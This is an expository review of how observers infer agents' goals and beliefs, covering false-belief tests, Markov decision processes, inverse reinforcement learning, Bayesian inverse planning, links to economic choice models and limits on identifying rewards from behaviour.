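# Inferring other agents' goals and beliefs with meta-learning and inverse reinforcement learning, in simulation and with people

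## Goals, beliefs and the settings in which they are inferred

Psychologists and computer scientists both study how an observer can work out what another agent (a person, an animal or a program) wants and believes from what it does. The task is hard because different combinations of wants and beliefs can lead to the same action. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student going to buy lunch from one of three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese or Mexican) on a campus with two parking spots for them. The student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and goes round a building to where the far spot comes into view. The Lebanese truck is there, and the student goes back to the Korean truck.

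Someone who saw only the first half of this walk could think that the student disliked Korean food or believed there was something better behind the building. The student's return makes the dislike less likely. Baker and colleagues showed the path as an animation to 16 people, who judged that the student wanted Mexican food most and had wrongly believed that the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot. They inferred this even though the Mexican truck had not come to campus that day and never appeared in the animation.

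Programs built to infer other agents' mental states have progressed much further with desires than with beliefs. Researchers have inferred preferences from real behaviour on a large scale. Engineers at Google, for example, inferred route preferences from the recorded trips of Google Maps users around the world. Most tests of inferred beliefs have used simulated agents, whose beliefs the experimenter can look up. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (Langley et al., 2022) found that more of the recent work was on preferences than on beliefs, and *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes most attempts to build such programs as attempts to learn preferences.

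### Theory of mind and false belief

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to another agent and to predict its behaviour from them. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do.

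Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched four short videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas, and after each she chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on a problem that required taking heavy cement blocks out of a box. Premack and Woodruff did not think this result was conclusive. Sarah might simply have recognised a familiar sequence of events. Or she might have understood that the actor wanted the bananas and picked what she would have done herself, without considering what the actor knew. They called this second ability a theory of mind restricted to purpose. Much of the machine-learning work on preferences is restricted in the same way, inferring what an agent wants without considering what it knows.

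A goal, in this literature, is an outcome that the agent acts to bring about. A belief is the set of probabilities that the agent assigns to the possible states of the world, and a false belief is one that does not match the actual state. Baker and colleagues add that beliefs arise from what the agent perceives and what it believed before, and that beliefs and desires together produce its actions. An observer can therefore reason forward from what the agent could see, or backward from where the agent went. Suppose a student walks past a Korean food truck to a far parking spot that the observer cannot see, and does not come back. The observer could still conclude that another truck was parked there and that the student liked it better than the Korean one.

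False beliefs have a special place in tests of theory of mind. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) traces the reason to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators on the chimpanzee paper. If chocolate is in a basket and a hungry animal is looking for food, an onlooker who knows where the chocolate is can predict that the animal will search the basket, without any idea of the animal's mind. Predictions based on the state of the world differ from predictions based on the animal's state of mind only when the animal is wrong about where the chocolate is.

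Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner based a test for children on this reasoning in 1983, and two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it into the Sally-Anne test for children with autism. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The child must say where Sally will look when she returns. As Leslie (2000) points out, the right answer depends both on Sally's desire for the marble and on her belief about where it is. Experimenters also ask where the marble really is and where it was at the start, so that a child who has lost track of the story does not pass by luck. Four-year-olds tend to answer correctly that Sally will look in the basket, while younger children tend to fail.

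Bloom and German argue that psychologists have read too much into those failures, which are weak evidence about a child even though passing the test is strong evidence. A child who takes the test has to follow two characters, remember two locations and understand that the question is where Sally will look rather than where she should. Three-year-olds also fail a parallel task that involves no false belief, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child must say what the photograph shows. And children can reason about minds before they pass the test. In an experiment by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds who wanted help getting a toy from a high shelf were more likely to name it and point to it when their parent had not seen where it went.

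That asymmetry holds less well for a program. A child hears the story a few times at most, whereas a program may have trained on thousands of episodes in which objects change places, and it could learn what usually follows a swap as a pattern of movement. Simulated versions of the test nonetheless keep its structure. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which an agent that prefers blue objects has to make a detour, and the blue object changes place during the detour. The observing program must predict whether the agent will head for the old location or the new one.

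### States, rewards and what the agent can see

Researchers turn the lunch scene into a problem that a program can solve by describing it as a Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice with five parts. A state specifies where the student stands and which truck, if any, occupies each spot. The actions are the steps the student can take. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to another. Here they are simple, since a step north moves the student north unless a wall is in the way. A reward is a number that represents how much the agent wants an outcome. Each truck has its own reward, and Baker and colleagues also subtract a small constant for every step. The discount factor sets how much less a reward counts the later it comes.

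The student's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An observer sees only the actions and must infer the reward behind them. Most simulated worlds in this field, including the food-truck animation, are gridworlds, which are flat maps of square cells that an agent moves through one cell at a time.

An ordinary Markov decision process cannot represent the student's mistake, because it assumes that the agent knows the true state. A student who preferred the Korean truck to the Lebanese one, and knew that the Lebanese truck was in the far spot, would have had no reason to walk past the Korean truck. A partially observable Markov decision process can represent the mistake, because the agent sees only part of the state and must act on its beliefs about the rest. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra,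 1998) brought techniques for such problems into artificial intelligence from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics. In the lunch scene, the student sets out with a belief made up of three probabilities, which sum to one: that the far spot holds the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. When the student sees the Lebanese truck from the corner, the probability that it is there rises to one.

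Reward and belief trade off against each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lunch from the Korean truck is worth 6 to the student, lunch from the Mexican truck is worth 10, and walking round the building subtracts 1 each way. Stopping at the Korean truck yields 6. Walking on yields 9 if the Mexican truck is there, and 4 if it is not and the student comes back. Walking on is therefore worth it if the student thinks the chance of finding the Mexican truck is above 0.4. If the Mexican lunch were worth 25, the student would walk on at any chance above 0.1. An observer who sees only the walk cannot tell whether the student moderately prefers Mexican food and is fairly confident the truck is there, or strongly prefers it and thinks the truck is probably not there.

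### Two ways of building an observer

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward and learns a policy that earns a lot of it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The researcher supplies a model of how the agent chooses actions, and the method looks for rewards that would explain the observed behaviour under that model. Inverse planning, a related Bayesian method, can also infer the agent's beliefs.

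Meta-learning replaces the hand-written model of how agents choose with experience of many agents. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) presents ToMnet, an early observer of this type, and describes the aim as "learning to learn" about new agents. In the lunch scene, the observer would train on the walks of thousands of simulated students, then watch a new student for a few lunchtimes and predict that student's next walk.

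In inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher writes down the assumptions, so anyone can inspect and dispute them. A meta-learned observer learns its assumptions from the agents it was trained on, so its expectations about a new agent depend on them. Both methods can still answer the same question. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe one of their experiments, in which the observer infers an agent's goal from a few episodes, as in effect inverse reinforcement learning.

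### Five settings for the evidence

Researchers have tried these methods in five settings, which differ in how much ground truth is available. Ground truth is the agent's actual goal or belief, known independently of the inference.

| Setting | The agent's true goal | The agent's true belief | The rules of its world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial agents in simulated worlds | Known for hand-written agents; for trained agents, the training reward is known | Known if the program stores or reports it | Known |
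| People judging simulated agents | At most a designer's stipulation; people's judgements are the yardstick | At most a designer's stipulation; people's judgements are the yardstick | Known |
| People acting in games or laboratory tasks | Partly known: the experimenter sets the payoffs | Unknown, though the experimenter controls what the person sees | Known |
| Behaviour recorded outside the laboratory | Unknown | Unknown | Partly known |
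| Live interaction with people | Usually unknown, though the person can state it | Unknown, though the person can state it | Partly known |

Even an artificial agent's goals and beliefs may not be fully known. A hand-written agent's reward is specified in its code, but no line of code specifies what a trained neural network believes, so Rabinowitz and colleagues gave their trained agents the extra task of estimating where the objects in the gridworld were. These estimates can serve as the agent's stated beliefs, though they may not exactly match whatever inside the network steers its movements.

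Baker and colleagues had people rate the desires and beliefs of a simulated student, then tested how closely their model matched those ratings. A model does well on this measure by agreeing with people, even where they are mistaken. The comparison therefore provides evidence about how human theory of mind works, and only indirectly about how accurately a program could infer a real student's desires and beliefs.

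In games and laboratory tasks, real people produce the behaviour and the experimenter controls the rules. The payoffs are a good guide to what a player wants, though some players also want to finish early or to please the experimenter. Known payoffs also help researchers infer beliefs. Langley and colleagues describe a method by Siddharth Reddy and others that uses several tasks with known rewards to learn a person's mistaken beliefs about how the environment works. The method can then use those beliefs to infer what the person wants in a new task.

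Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, consider a pedestrian who often visits a place and then stops going. The person may believe that it has closed, or may have lost interest in it. In their simulated town, all 24 destinations are open and each agent has a list of those it believes to be open, so any belief that a destination is closed is false. Logs of real journeys don't include such lists. They can confirm that a program predicted the right destination, but not that it inferred the right belief, because a program that had only picked up a change of habit might make the same prediction.

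In live interaction the observer also acts, and its actions change what the person sees and does next. Mao and colleagues describe a formal version in which a robot and a person work on a task with a shared reward, which the robot must learn as they go. Unlike an observer working from old records, the robot can ask the person questions, or act and watch the response. This version assumes that the person acts rationally on the shared reward, but Mao and colleagues caution that human behaviour also has non-rational sources.

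## How inverse reinforcement learning infers goals and beliefs

In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer assumes a reward, works out how an agent with that reward would behave, compares this with what the agent did, and revises the assumed reward to reduce the difference. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, define a forward model as a theory that predicts actions from wants and beliefs, and an inverse model as one that infers wants and beliefs from actions. An inverse model usually contains a forward model.

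Stuart Russell named the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. In his formulation, the observer starts with a record of the agent's behaviour in various circumstances, the agent's sensory inputs if needed, and a model of its environment if available (Ruiz-Serra and Harré, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, 2023). Most early methods did not use the sensory inputs and assumed that the agent knew the state of the world.

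In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir say the main advantage of learning rewards rather than copying a policy is that rewards describe a task more briefly and still apply when the environment changes. In the lunch scene, copying the policy would mean recording what the student does at each point on the campus. That record would be useless if a path closed, but an observer who knew how much the student liked each truck could work out the new route.

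### Rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell began with an agent that never makes mistakes and an observer who knows its whole policy. For a world with a finite number of states, they described every reward under which that policy is optimal. The reward must satisfy this condition for every action a that the agent could have taken instead:

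(T₁ − Tₐ)(I − γT₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R is the list of rewards, one for each state. T₁ is the table of transition probabilities when the agent takes its usual action in each state, and Tₐ is the same table for the alternative action. The discount factor is γ, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The expression (I − γT₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent will collect from each state onwards if it keeps to its policy. The first bracket compares where the usual and alternative actions lead. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the usual action leads on average to states at least as valuable as those the alternative leads to.

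Many reward functions can make the observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes all actions equally good. Later proofs established the extent of this ambiguity. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell looked for a reward that makes the usual action much better than the next best one. They also penalised the total size of the rewards, which favours explanations in which only a few states have nonzero reward.

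Observers rarely know a whole policy, so Ng and Russell also wrote an algorithm for recorded trips. It expresses the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance walked or the type of food at the end. The algorithm starts with an initial guess for the weights, finds the best policy for them and simulates trips under that policy. It then adjusts the weights so that the recorded trips earn more reward than the simulated ones, and repeats these steps.

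### Allowing for imperfect choices

Under a strict test of optimality, a single mistake by the agent can rule out its true reward. Most later methods therefore assume softmax choice, in which better actions are more likely but worse ones remain possible:

P(a | s) = exp(αQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ(s, a′))

The left side is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then continues acting. Here exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over every action a′ available in s, so that the probabilities add up to one. When α is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when α is high, it almost always takes the best action. Ruiz-Serra and Harré interpret α as the degree of rationality the observer attributes to the agent.

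With the lunch values used earlier (6 for stopping, 9 or 4 for walking on), a student who puts the chance of finding the Mexican truck at 0.6 has an expected value of 7 for walking on. The student walks on with probability 0.73 if α is 1 and 0.99 if α is 5. Seeing the student stop would therefore be weak evidence against this explanation if α is 1 and strong evidence against it if α is 5.

Q depends on what the agent will do later, so the observer also needs a rule for valuing future states. The soft Bellman equation provides one. In two parts, it is:

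Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a)V(s′)

V(s) = (1/α) log Σ exp(αQ(s, a′))

In the first line, r(s, a) is the immediate reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. V is the value of being in a state. The second line computes V from the Q of every available action, where log is the natural logarithm. Because each line depends on the other, a computer starts from a guess and applies them in turn until the values converge.

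An ordinary Bellman equation sets V equal to the highest Q, which for the student is 7. The soft version gives 7.31 when α is 1 and approaches 7 as α grows.

### The same equations in economics

Economists in a field called dynamic discrete choice had reached these equations more than a decade before Ng and Russell's paper. They infer people's preferences from sequences of choices among a fixed set of options. In 1987, John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of single choices to sequences of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures.

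The best policy in a Markov decision process generally picks the same action every time the agent is in a given state, but real people in the same recorded state make different choices. To explain this, Rust assumed that each action carries a small extra reward, called a preference shock, which changes from one occasion to the next and is known to the person but not to the observer. A student might usually prefer Mexican food but want noodles today. The person always takes the best action, but the choices look partly random to the observer. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a lopsided bell shape, the choice probabilities take exactly the softmax form. The values then satisfy the soft Bellman equation, and 1/α measures how large the shocks are.

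Machine-learning researchers started from entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. If an agent receives its usual reward plus a bonus of 1/α times the entropy of its policy, its best policy is again softmax. The student who walks on with probability 0.73 earns an average of 6.73, and the entropy of that choice is 0.58, which add up to the soft value of 7.31. In Rust's model, the extra 0.58 is the average shock attached to the action the student picks, or what the student gains by being able to follow the day's whim.

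The two models make the same predictions, so we cannot tell from a person's choices which one describes the person better. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake. They cite work by Filip Matejka and Alisdair McKay in which entropy represents the cost of gathering information before a choice.

The computations also work the same way. In Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, an outer loop tries different rewards, and an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for each one and calculates how probable the recorded choices would be under that reward. The two fields mostly differ in how they use the reward. Machine-learning researchers often use it to train a program to do the same task, while economists use it to predict behaviour under untried policies. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars so heavily that past records give little evidence of how people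 would respond to a lower rate. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

### Probabilities for whole paths

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied softmax to whole paths instead of single actions. They wanted to model the routes of taxi drivers, and described each route by features such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns. Many different distributions over routes would reproduce the drivers' average totals for these features. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, because it matches the totals without favouring any route for other reasons.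 Where each action has a certain outcome, it has this form:

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Here ζ (zeta) stands for a path, f(ζ) for its feature totals and θ (theta) for the weights the driver puts on them. Multiplying each total by its weight and adding up the results gives θ · f(ζ), the total reward of the path. Dividing by Z(θ), the sum of exp(θ · f(ζ)) over all possible paths, makes the probabilities add up to one. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and a path whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely.

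To find the weights, a program compares the drivers' feature totals with those the model predicts. If the drivers use motorways more than predicted, it raises the weight on motorway miles, and it keeps adjusting the weights until the totals match. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is impractical. Instead, the program works backward from the destination to find the probability of each turn at each junction, then forward from the start to find how often a driver would use each road.

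Applying softmax to paths gives different predictions from applying it to single actions. Suppose a driver can leave a town by two roads. One goes straight to the destination, and the other splits into two branches that both end there. All three routes earn the same reward. In the path model, each route has a probability of one third. If the driver chooses between the two roads by softmax, using the value of the best route beyond each, the direct road has a probability of one half and each branch has a probability of one quarter.

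The soft Bellman equation removes the discrepancy. With α at 1 and no discounting, having two equally good branches adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the value of the second road, so a driver chooses it two thirds of the time. Neither split is obviously accurate for people. A driver who sees the two branches as one route with a small variation might well choose each road half the time.

When actions have uncertain outcomes, the 2008 formula is only an approximation. Rawat and Rust explain that it counts the randomness of the world as well as that of the agent's choices, which biases the modelled agent towards taking risks. Ziebart corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness of the choices. The corrected method again yields the soft Bellman equation and is almost identical to Rust's model.

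### Keeping several explanations in play

All of these methods end with one set of rewards. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir argued that behaviour usually contains too little information to justify a single answer, and showed that even in a world of four states, three quite different rewards could explain the same policy. Their Bayesian method gives every possible reward a probability:

P(R | O) = P(O | R)P(R) / P(O)

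O is the record of states and actions, and R is a candidate reward. The prior, P(R), is how probable the observer thought the reward was before seeing the record. The likelihood, P(O | R), is how probable the recorded actions would be if the agent had that reward. The observer computes it one action at a time, using the softmax choice rule. P(O) is the same for every candidate, so the observer can ignore it when comparing them. The posterior, P(R | O), is how probable the reward is given the record.

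Ramachandran and Amir calculated Q as if the agent would act perfectly from the next step onward. Their model therefore treats a poor choice as a mistake, whereas Rust's would attribute it to a reason known only to the agent.

The prior encodes the observer's background knowledge. If most states probably don't matter to the agent, a suitable prior concentrates the rewards near zero. If the agent is probably heading for a goal, a better prior gives most states low rewards and a few states high ones. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm for a fully known, optimal policy returns the most probable reward under a particular prior that concentrates rewards near zero. The earlier method therefore relied on an unstated assumption about what agents want.

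They then tested the Bayesian method on simulated agents in random worlds of 10 to 1,000 states. One type of agent had stopped learning shortly before it reached the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method estimated the agents' true rewards more closely than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. The method assumes that agents choose by softmax, and neither type did, so it tolerated at least these departures from its assumptions.

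### Adding beliefs

The methods so far assume that the agent's beliefs are correct. Economists call a version of this assumption rational expectations: people's subjective probabilities match the actual ones. To drop it, the observer scores pairs, each made up of a belief b and a reward R:

P(b, R | actions) ∝ P(actions | b, R) × P(b) × P(R)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". For every pair, the observer multiplies the likelihood of the actions by the two priors, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so they add up to one. This method is inverse planning, which Baker and colleagues used in their food-truck model.

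In an invented example, someone walks past a nearby café, A, to a more distant one, B. Beforehand, the observer thinks the person is equally likely to prefer either café and has a 0.1 chance of believing A is closed. The observer also estimates how likely the person would be to walk past A in each case. If the person prefers A and thinks it is open, the probability is 0.05. If they prefer B and think A is open, it is 0.90, because they might occasionally settle for the nearer café. If they think A is closed, it is 0.95, whichever café they prefer.

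| What the person wants and believes | Prior | Chance of walking past | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A, thinks A is open | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.04 |
| Prefers A, thinks A is closed | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.09 |
| Prefers B, thinks A is open | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.4050 | 0.78 |
| Prefers B, thinks A is closed | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.5225, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior. The probability that the person prefers B rises from 0.5 to about 0.87, while the probability that the person believes A is closed rises only from 0.1 to about 0.18.

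Suppose instead that it is a public holiday, and the observer thinks there is an even chance that the person believes A is closed. The same walk now gives a probability of about 0.65 that the person prefers B and about 0.67 that the person believes A is closed. The walk is much weaker evidence of a preference because a belief that A is closed would now also explain it well.

Once the observer has seen the walk, learning what the person believed also changes its estimate of what they prefer. If it learns that the person thought A was open, the probability that they prefer B is 0.95. If it learns that they thought A was closed, the probability falls back to 0.5, because the walk is then no evidence about their preference. An observer who assumed rational expectations and knew that A was open would assign 0.95 right away, and would be confidently wrong about a person who loved A but had misread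 its opening hours.

Multiplying the two priors also assumes that preferences and beliefs are independent, but in life they are often related. For example, regular customers of A are more likely to know when it opens. An observer can account for this by giving each pair of preference and belief its own prior, but must then justify more numbers.

The example uses assumed values for the four probabilities of walking past. In a full model, the observer calculates them by solving a partially observable Markov decision process for the agent and applying softmax to the resulting action values. The observer also has to track what the agent could see at each step, because seeing an open door partway through the walk would change the agent's belief.

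### Theory of mind as the same computation

*Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (Jara-Ettinger, 2019) reviews the idea that people do something like inverse reinforcement learning whenever they interpret one another. On this account, people have a mental model of other minds that is roughly equivalent to a reinforcement-learning program. They predict what someone will do by running the model forward with the beliefs and desires they think that person has, and they infer beliefs and desires by working backward from the person's actions.

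Jara-Ettinger gives the example of a friend who fails to turn up for coffee. The friend may have lost track of time or got the date wrong. Then you remember that the coffee shop has a second branch next to the friend's office, and realise that the friend is probably waiting there. You kept looking after finding an explanation that fitted because it could still have been false. Bayesian inference likewise compares all the candidate explanations. Jara-Ettinger cites experiments with simple animated displays, including those by Baker and colleagues, in which Bayesian inference produced judgements similar to people's.

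The mathematics of inverse reinforcement learning doesn't fully match how people ordinarily think about each other's minds. Researchers disagree about whether a reward function represents a goal, a desire or an intention tied to one context. The models represent beliefs about every possible state of the world, but people infer each other's beliefs a few at a time. If Sally sips from a coffee cup and spits out old wine, an onlooker concludes that she didn't know about the wine, without considering whether she knows the speed of sound. Jara-Ettinger suggests that people assume others see the world much as they do, and keep track only of the differences that matter. Rewards that assign a number to each state also can't easily represent desires that depend on one another, such as wanting coffee only after eating.

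People also choose less rationally than the model assumes. Ho and Griffiths state that the assumption of human rationality is false, citing decades of work that began with Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. This is a smaller problem for Jara-Ettinger's proposal than for engineers who use the method. People may well understand each other through a simplified picture of how minds work, in which case a psychologist should model that simplified picture. But a program that has to infer what a real person wants will make errors wherever the picture is wrong.

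### The cost of a plan for every hypothesis

The observer has to solve a planning problem to score each hypothesis. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues note in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the standard Bayesian method may have to do this thousands of times. Each problem also takes a lot of computation. According to Rawat and Rust, the number of operations in one round of updates to the Bellman equation grows with the number of actions multiplied by the square of the number of states.

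Including beliefs makes the planning problem much larger. On a campus of 100 cells with four possible moves, one round of planning takes about 40,000 operations if the agent knows where everything is. If the agent is unsure which of three things is in the far spot, and each probability can move in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible beliefs and 6,600 combinations of belief and position. One round then takes about 174 million operations without shortcuts. If the observer considers seven levels of liking for each of three trucks, it needs a separate plan for each of 343 possible rewards.

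Researchers have found several ways to reduce the computation. Ramachandran and Amir moved through the possible rewards in small steps. Neighbouring rewards usually have similar best policies, so their program could update the previous plan instead of starting again. Bajgar and colleagues proposed values of Q first and then worked out which reward would produce them, which takes far less computation than going from rewards to Q. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published an older shortcut in economics in 1993. They estimated the choice probabilities directly from data and used them in place of repeated planning.

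The economists' shortcut needs many recorded choices, but someone interpreting a stranger's walk has only one. Ho and Griffiths see this as a general difference between engineering and cognitive science. Cognitive scientists want to explain how people infer so much from a few observations and a lot of background knowledge, so they favour Bayesian methods. Engineers usually have a lot of recorded behaviour, so they favour methods that can handle large datasets.

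Jara-Ettinger proposes combining the two kinds of observer. A neural network trained in advance would quickly turn the observed actions into a few candidate mental states. A planning model would then refine those candidates and use them to predict and explain the agent's actions.

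## Mathematical limits on what behaviour reveals

Faster computation lets an observer score more explanations, but it does not help when several of them fit the behaviour equally well. Data identify an explanation if, even with unlimited data, no other explanation would fit. Behaviour alone does not identify an agent's rewards, and even more ambiguity remains when the agent's beliefs are also unknown. Theorists have worked out how much ambiguity remains and which extra observations or assumptions would remove it.

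### Counting the unknowns

Rawat and Rust introduce the problem by counting. Suppose a world has 10 states with 4 actions in each, and an observer has watched an agent long enough to know its policy exactly. The four action probabilities in each state add up to one, so three of them determine the fourth, and the whole policy contains 30 free numbers.

Explaining this behaviour takes far more numbers. Each of the 4 actions in each of the 10 states has a reward, which makes 40 numbers. For each of those 40 combinations, the agent has beliefs about which state will come next. These beliefs add 360 numbers, nine for each combination, because the tenth probability follows from the other nine. The discount factor brings the total to 401. (Rawat and Rust's printed formula gives 431, because it counts all ten probabilities for each combination and only three rewards per state.) The 30 numbers known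 from behaviour cannot in general determine 401 unknown ones.

Even an observer that knows the agent's beliefs and discount factor has to find 40 rewards from 30 numbers. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the ten missing numbers correspond to the values of the ten states. For any ten values the observer picks, exactly one set of rewards is consistent with both those values and the observed policy. Their proof covers agents that follow the soft Bellman equation. An agent that never makes mistakes reveals even less, because its choices show which action is best but not by how much.

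### Different rewards, same behaviour

One simple formula produces a reward that fits any softmax behaviour perfectly:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

With α set to 1, the reward for action a in state s is log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the observed probability of that action. An action the agent takes 73% of the time gets a reward of −0.31, and one it takes 27% of the time gets −1.31. The exponentials of these rewards are the original probabilities, which add up to one, so the soft Bellman equation gives every state a value of log 1, or zero. Future states therefore don't affect the agent's choice, and applying softmax to the rewards gives back the observed policy. This method, which Rawat and Rust call a trivial estimator, explains the agent's actions by saying that it likes doing them.

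The trivial reward is a special case of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Start with the true reward r and choose any function h that assigns a number to each state:

rₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a)h(s′) − h(s)

The new reward adds a bonus that depends on the state the agent moves to, then subtracts it at the next step. Over a whole path, the added terms cancel except for the −h(s) at the start. That term is the same for every action available in s, so it does not affect the agent's choice. Setting h equal to the agent's value function V produces the trivial reward.

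In an invented example, a student at a junction can turn left to a Mexican food truck or right to a Korean one, and buys lunch on arrival. There is no discounting. The last row of the table uses shaping, with h equal to 3 at the Mexican truck and 0 elsewhere.

| Reward | Turning left | Turning right | Mexican lunch | Korean lunch | Chance of turning left | Chance after the trucks swap places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
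| True | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Trivial | −0.31 | −1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Shaped | 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

The first student likes Mexican food best. The second doesn't care about food and prefers turning left. The third prefers Korean food but loves turning left. All three behave identically until the trucks swap places, and then they behave very differently.

The ambiguity is therefore harmless to an observer who only wants to predict the student in the same surroundings, but it matters for transfer, which was the main reason for inferring rewards instead of copying the policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that when rewards can depend on where an action leads as well as on the action, none of the standard choice models can guarantee transfer to new transition probabilities. Even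 if the new environment differs in only one state, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour disagree as much as possible about how to act in the new one.

An observer can rule out many of these rewards by assuming that the agent cares only about where it is. Turning left then has no reward of its own, and the student's original behaviour is enough to show that Mexican lunch is worth 1 more than Korean. Rawat and Rust describe a method by Justin Fu and colleagues that makes this assumption. Fu's team tested it on a simulated four-legged walker by disabling two of its legs. A program trained to imitate the original walking failed completely, but one that used the inferred reward learned to crawl. The proof behind the method requires that an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome, and that rewards depend only on the state. The second condition excludes people who care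 about effort or fares as well as destinations.

Economists often assume instead that they know the reward of one action in every state, which supplies the ten missing numbers. In a study of people reading serial fiction, they might set the reward for giving up the story at zero. If that is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, but the model will still fit the recorded choices perfectly, so they can't detect the error from the data.

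### Watching the agent in a second environment

The swapped trucks can also help the observer. Under softmax with α at 1, the logarithm of the odds of turning left equals the difference in total reward between the two routes. Before the swap, the observer learns that:

(left − right) + (Mexican − Korean) = 1

After the swap, turning left leads to the Korean truck, and the observer learns that:

(left − right) − (Mexican − Korean) = −1

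Adding the equations shows that the student doesn't care which way to turn. Subtracting them shows that Mexican lunch is worth 1 more than Korean.

Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If an observer knows an agent's policies in two sufficiently different environments, it can recover the reward up to an added constant, which has no effect on choices. The environments can differ in their transition probabilities or in the agent's discount factor. They are sufficiently different if every change to the reward, other than adding a constant, would alter the agent's policy in at least one of them. Environments that barely meet this condition are of little practical use, because small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

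An earlier paper, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), studied the case where the agent always acts optimally and the observer chooses the environments. It showed that a small number of well-chosen environments is enough to recover the reward up to its scale and an added constant. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. For a softmax agent, an observer who knows α can also recover the scale, because the agent makes a mistake less often when the mistake loses it more reward.

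Few observers can choose environments so freely. A psychologist can rebuild a mouse's maze, but a researcher studying commuters cannot rearrange their city. Collecting behaviour in each new environment also takes time and money. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) used significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a reward that transferred. Their method first cycles through the available environments to get a reliable estimate, then picks whichever environment would most reduce the remaining uncertainty.

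These methods also assume the agent wants the same things in every environment and knows how each one works. Suppose the student hasn't noticed the trucks have swapped places, and still turns left with probability 0.73. The right-hand side of the second equation becomes 1 instead of −1. An observer who assumes the student knows about the swap will conclude that the student likes turning left and doesn't care about the food.

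### Assuming the beliefs or assuming the rewards

Most work on inferring rewards assumes rational expectations, so the observer can estimate the 360 unknown beliefs from records of what actually happened. Under this assumption, the observer mistakes the agent's false beliefs for preferences, as in the café example.

Researchers usually assume a discount factor as well. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) cites a 1994 proof by Rust that behaviour does not identify the discount factor without additional restrictions. The paper explores restrictions on the shape of the payoffs that would identify it. Such restrictions can come from economic theory, but an observer who relies on them must already know something about what people want.

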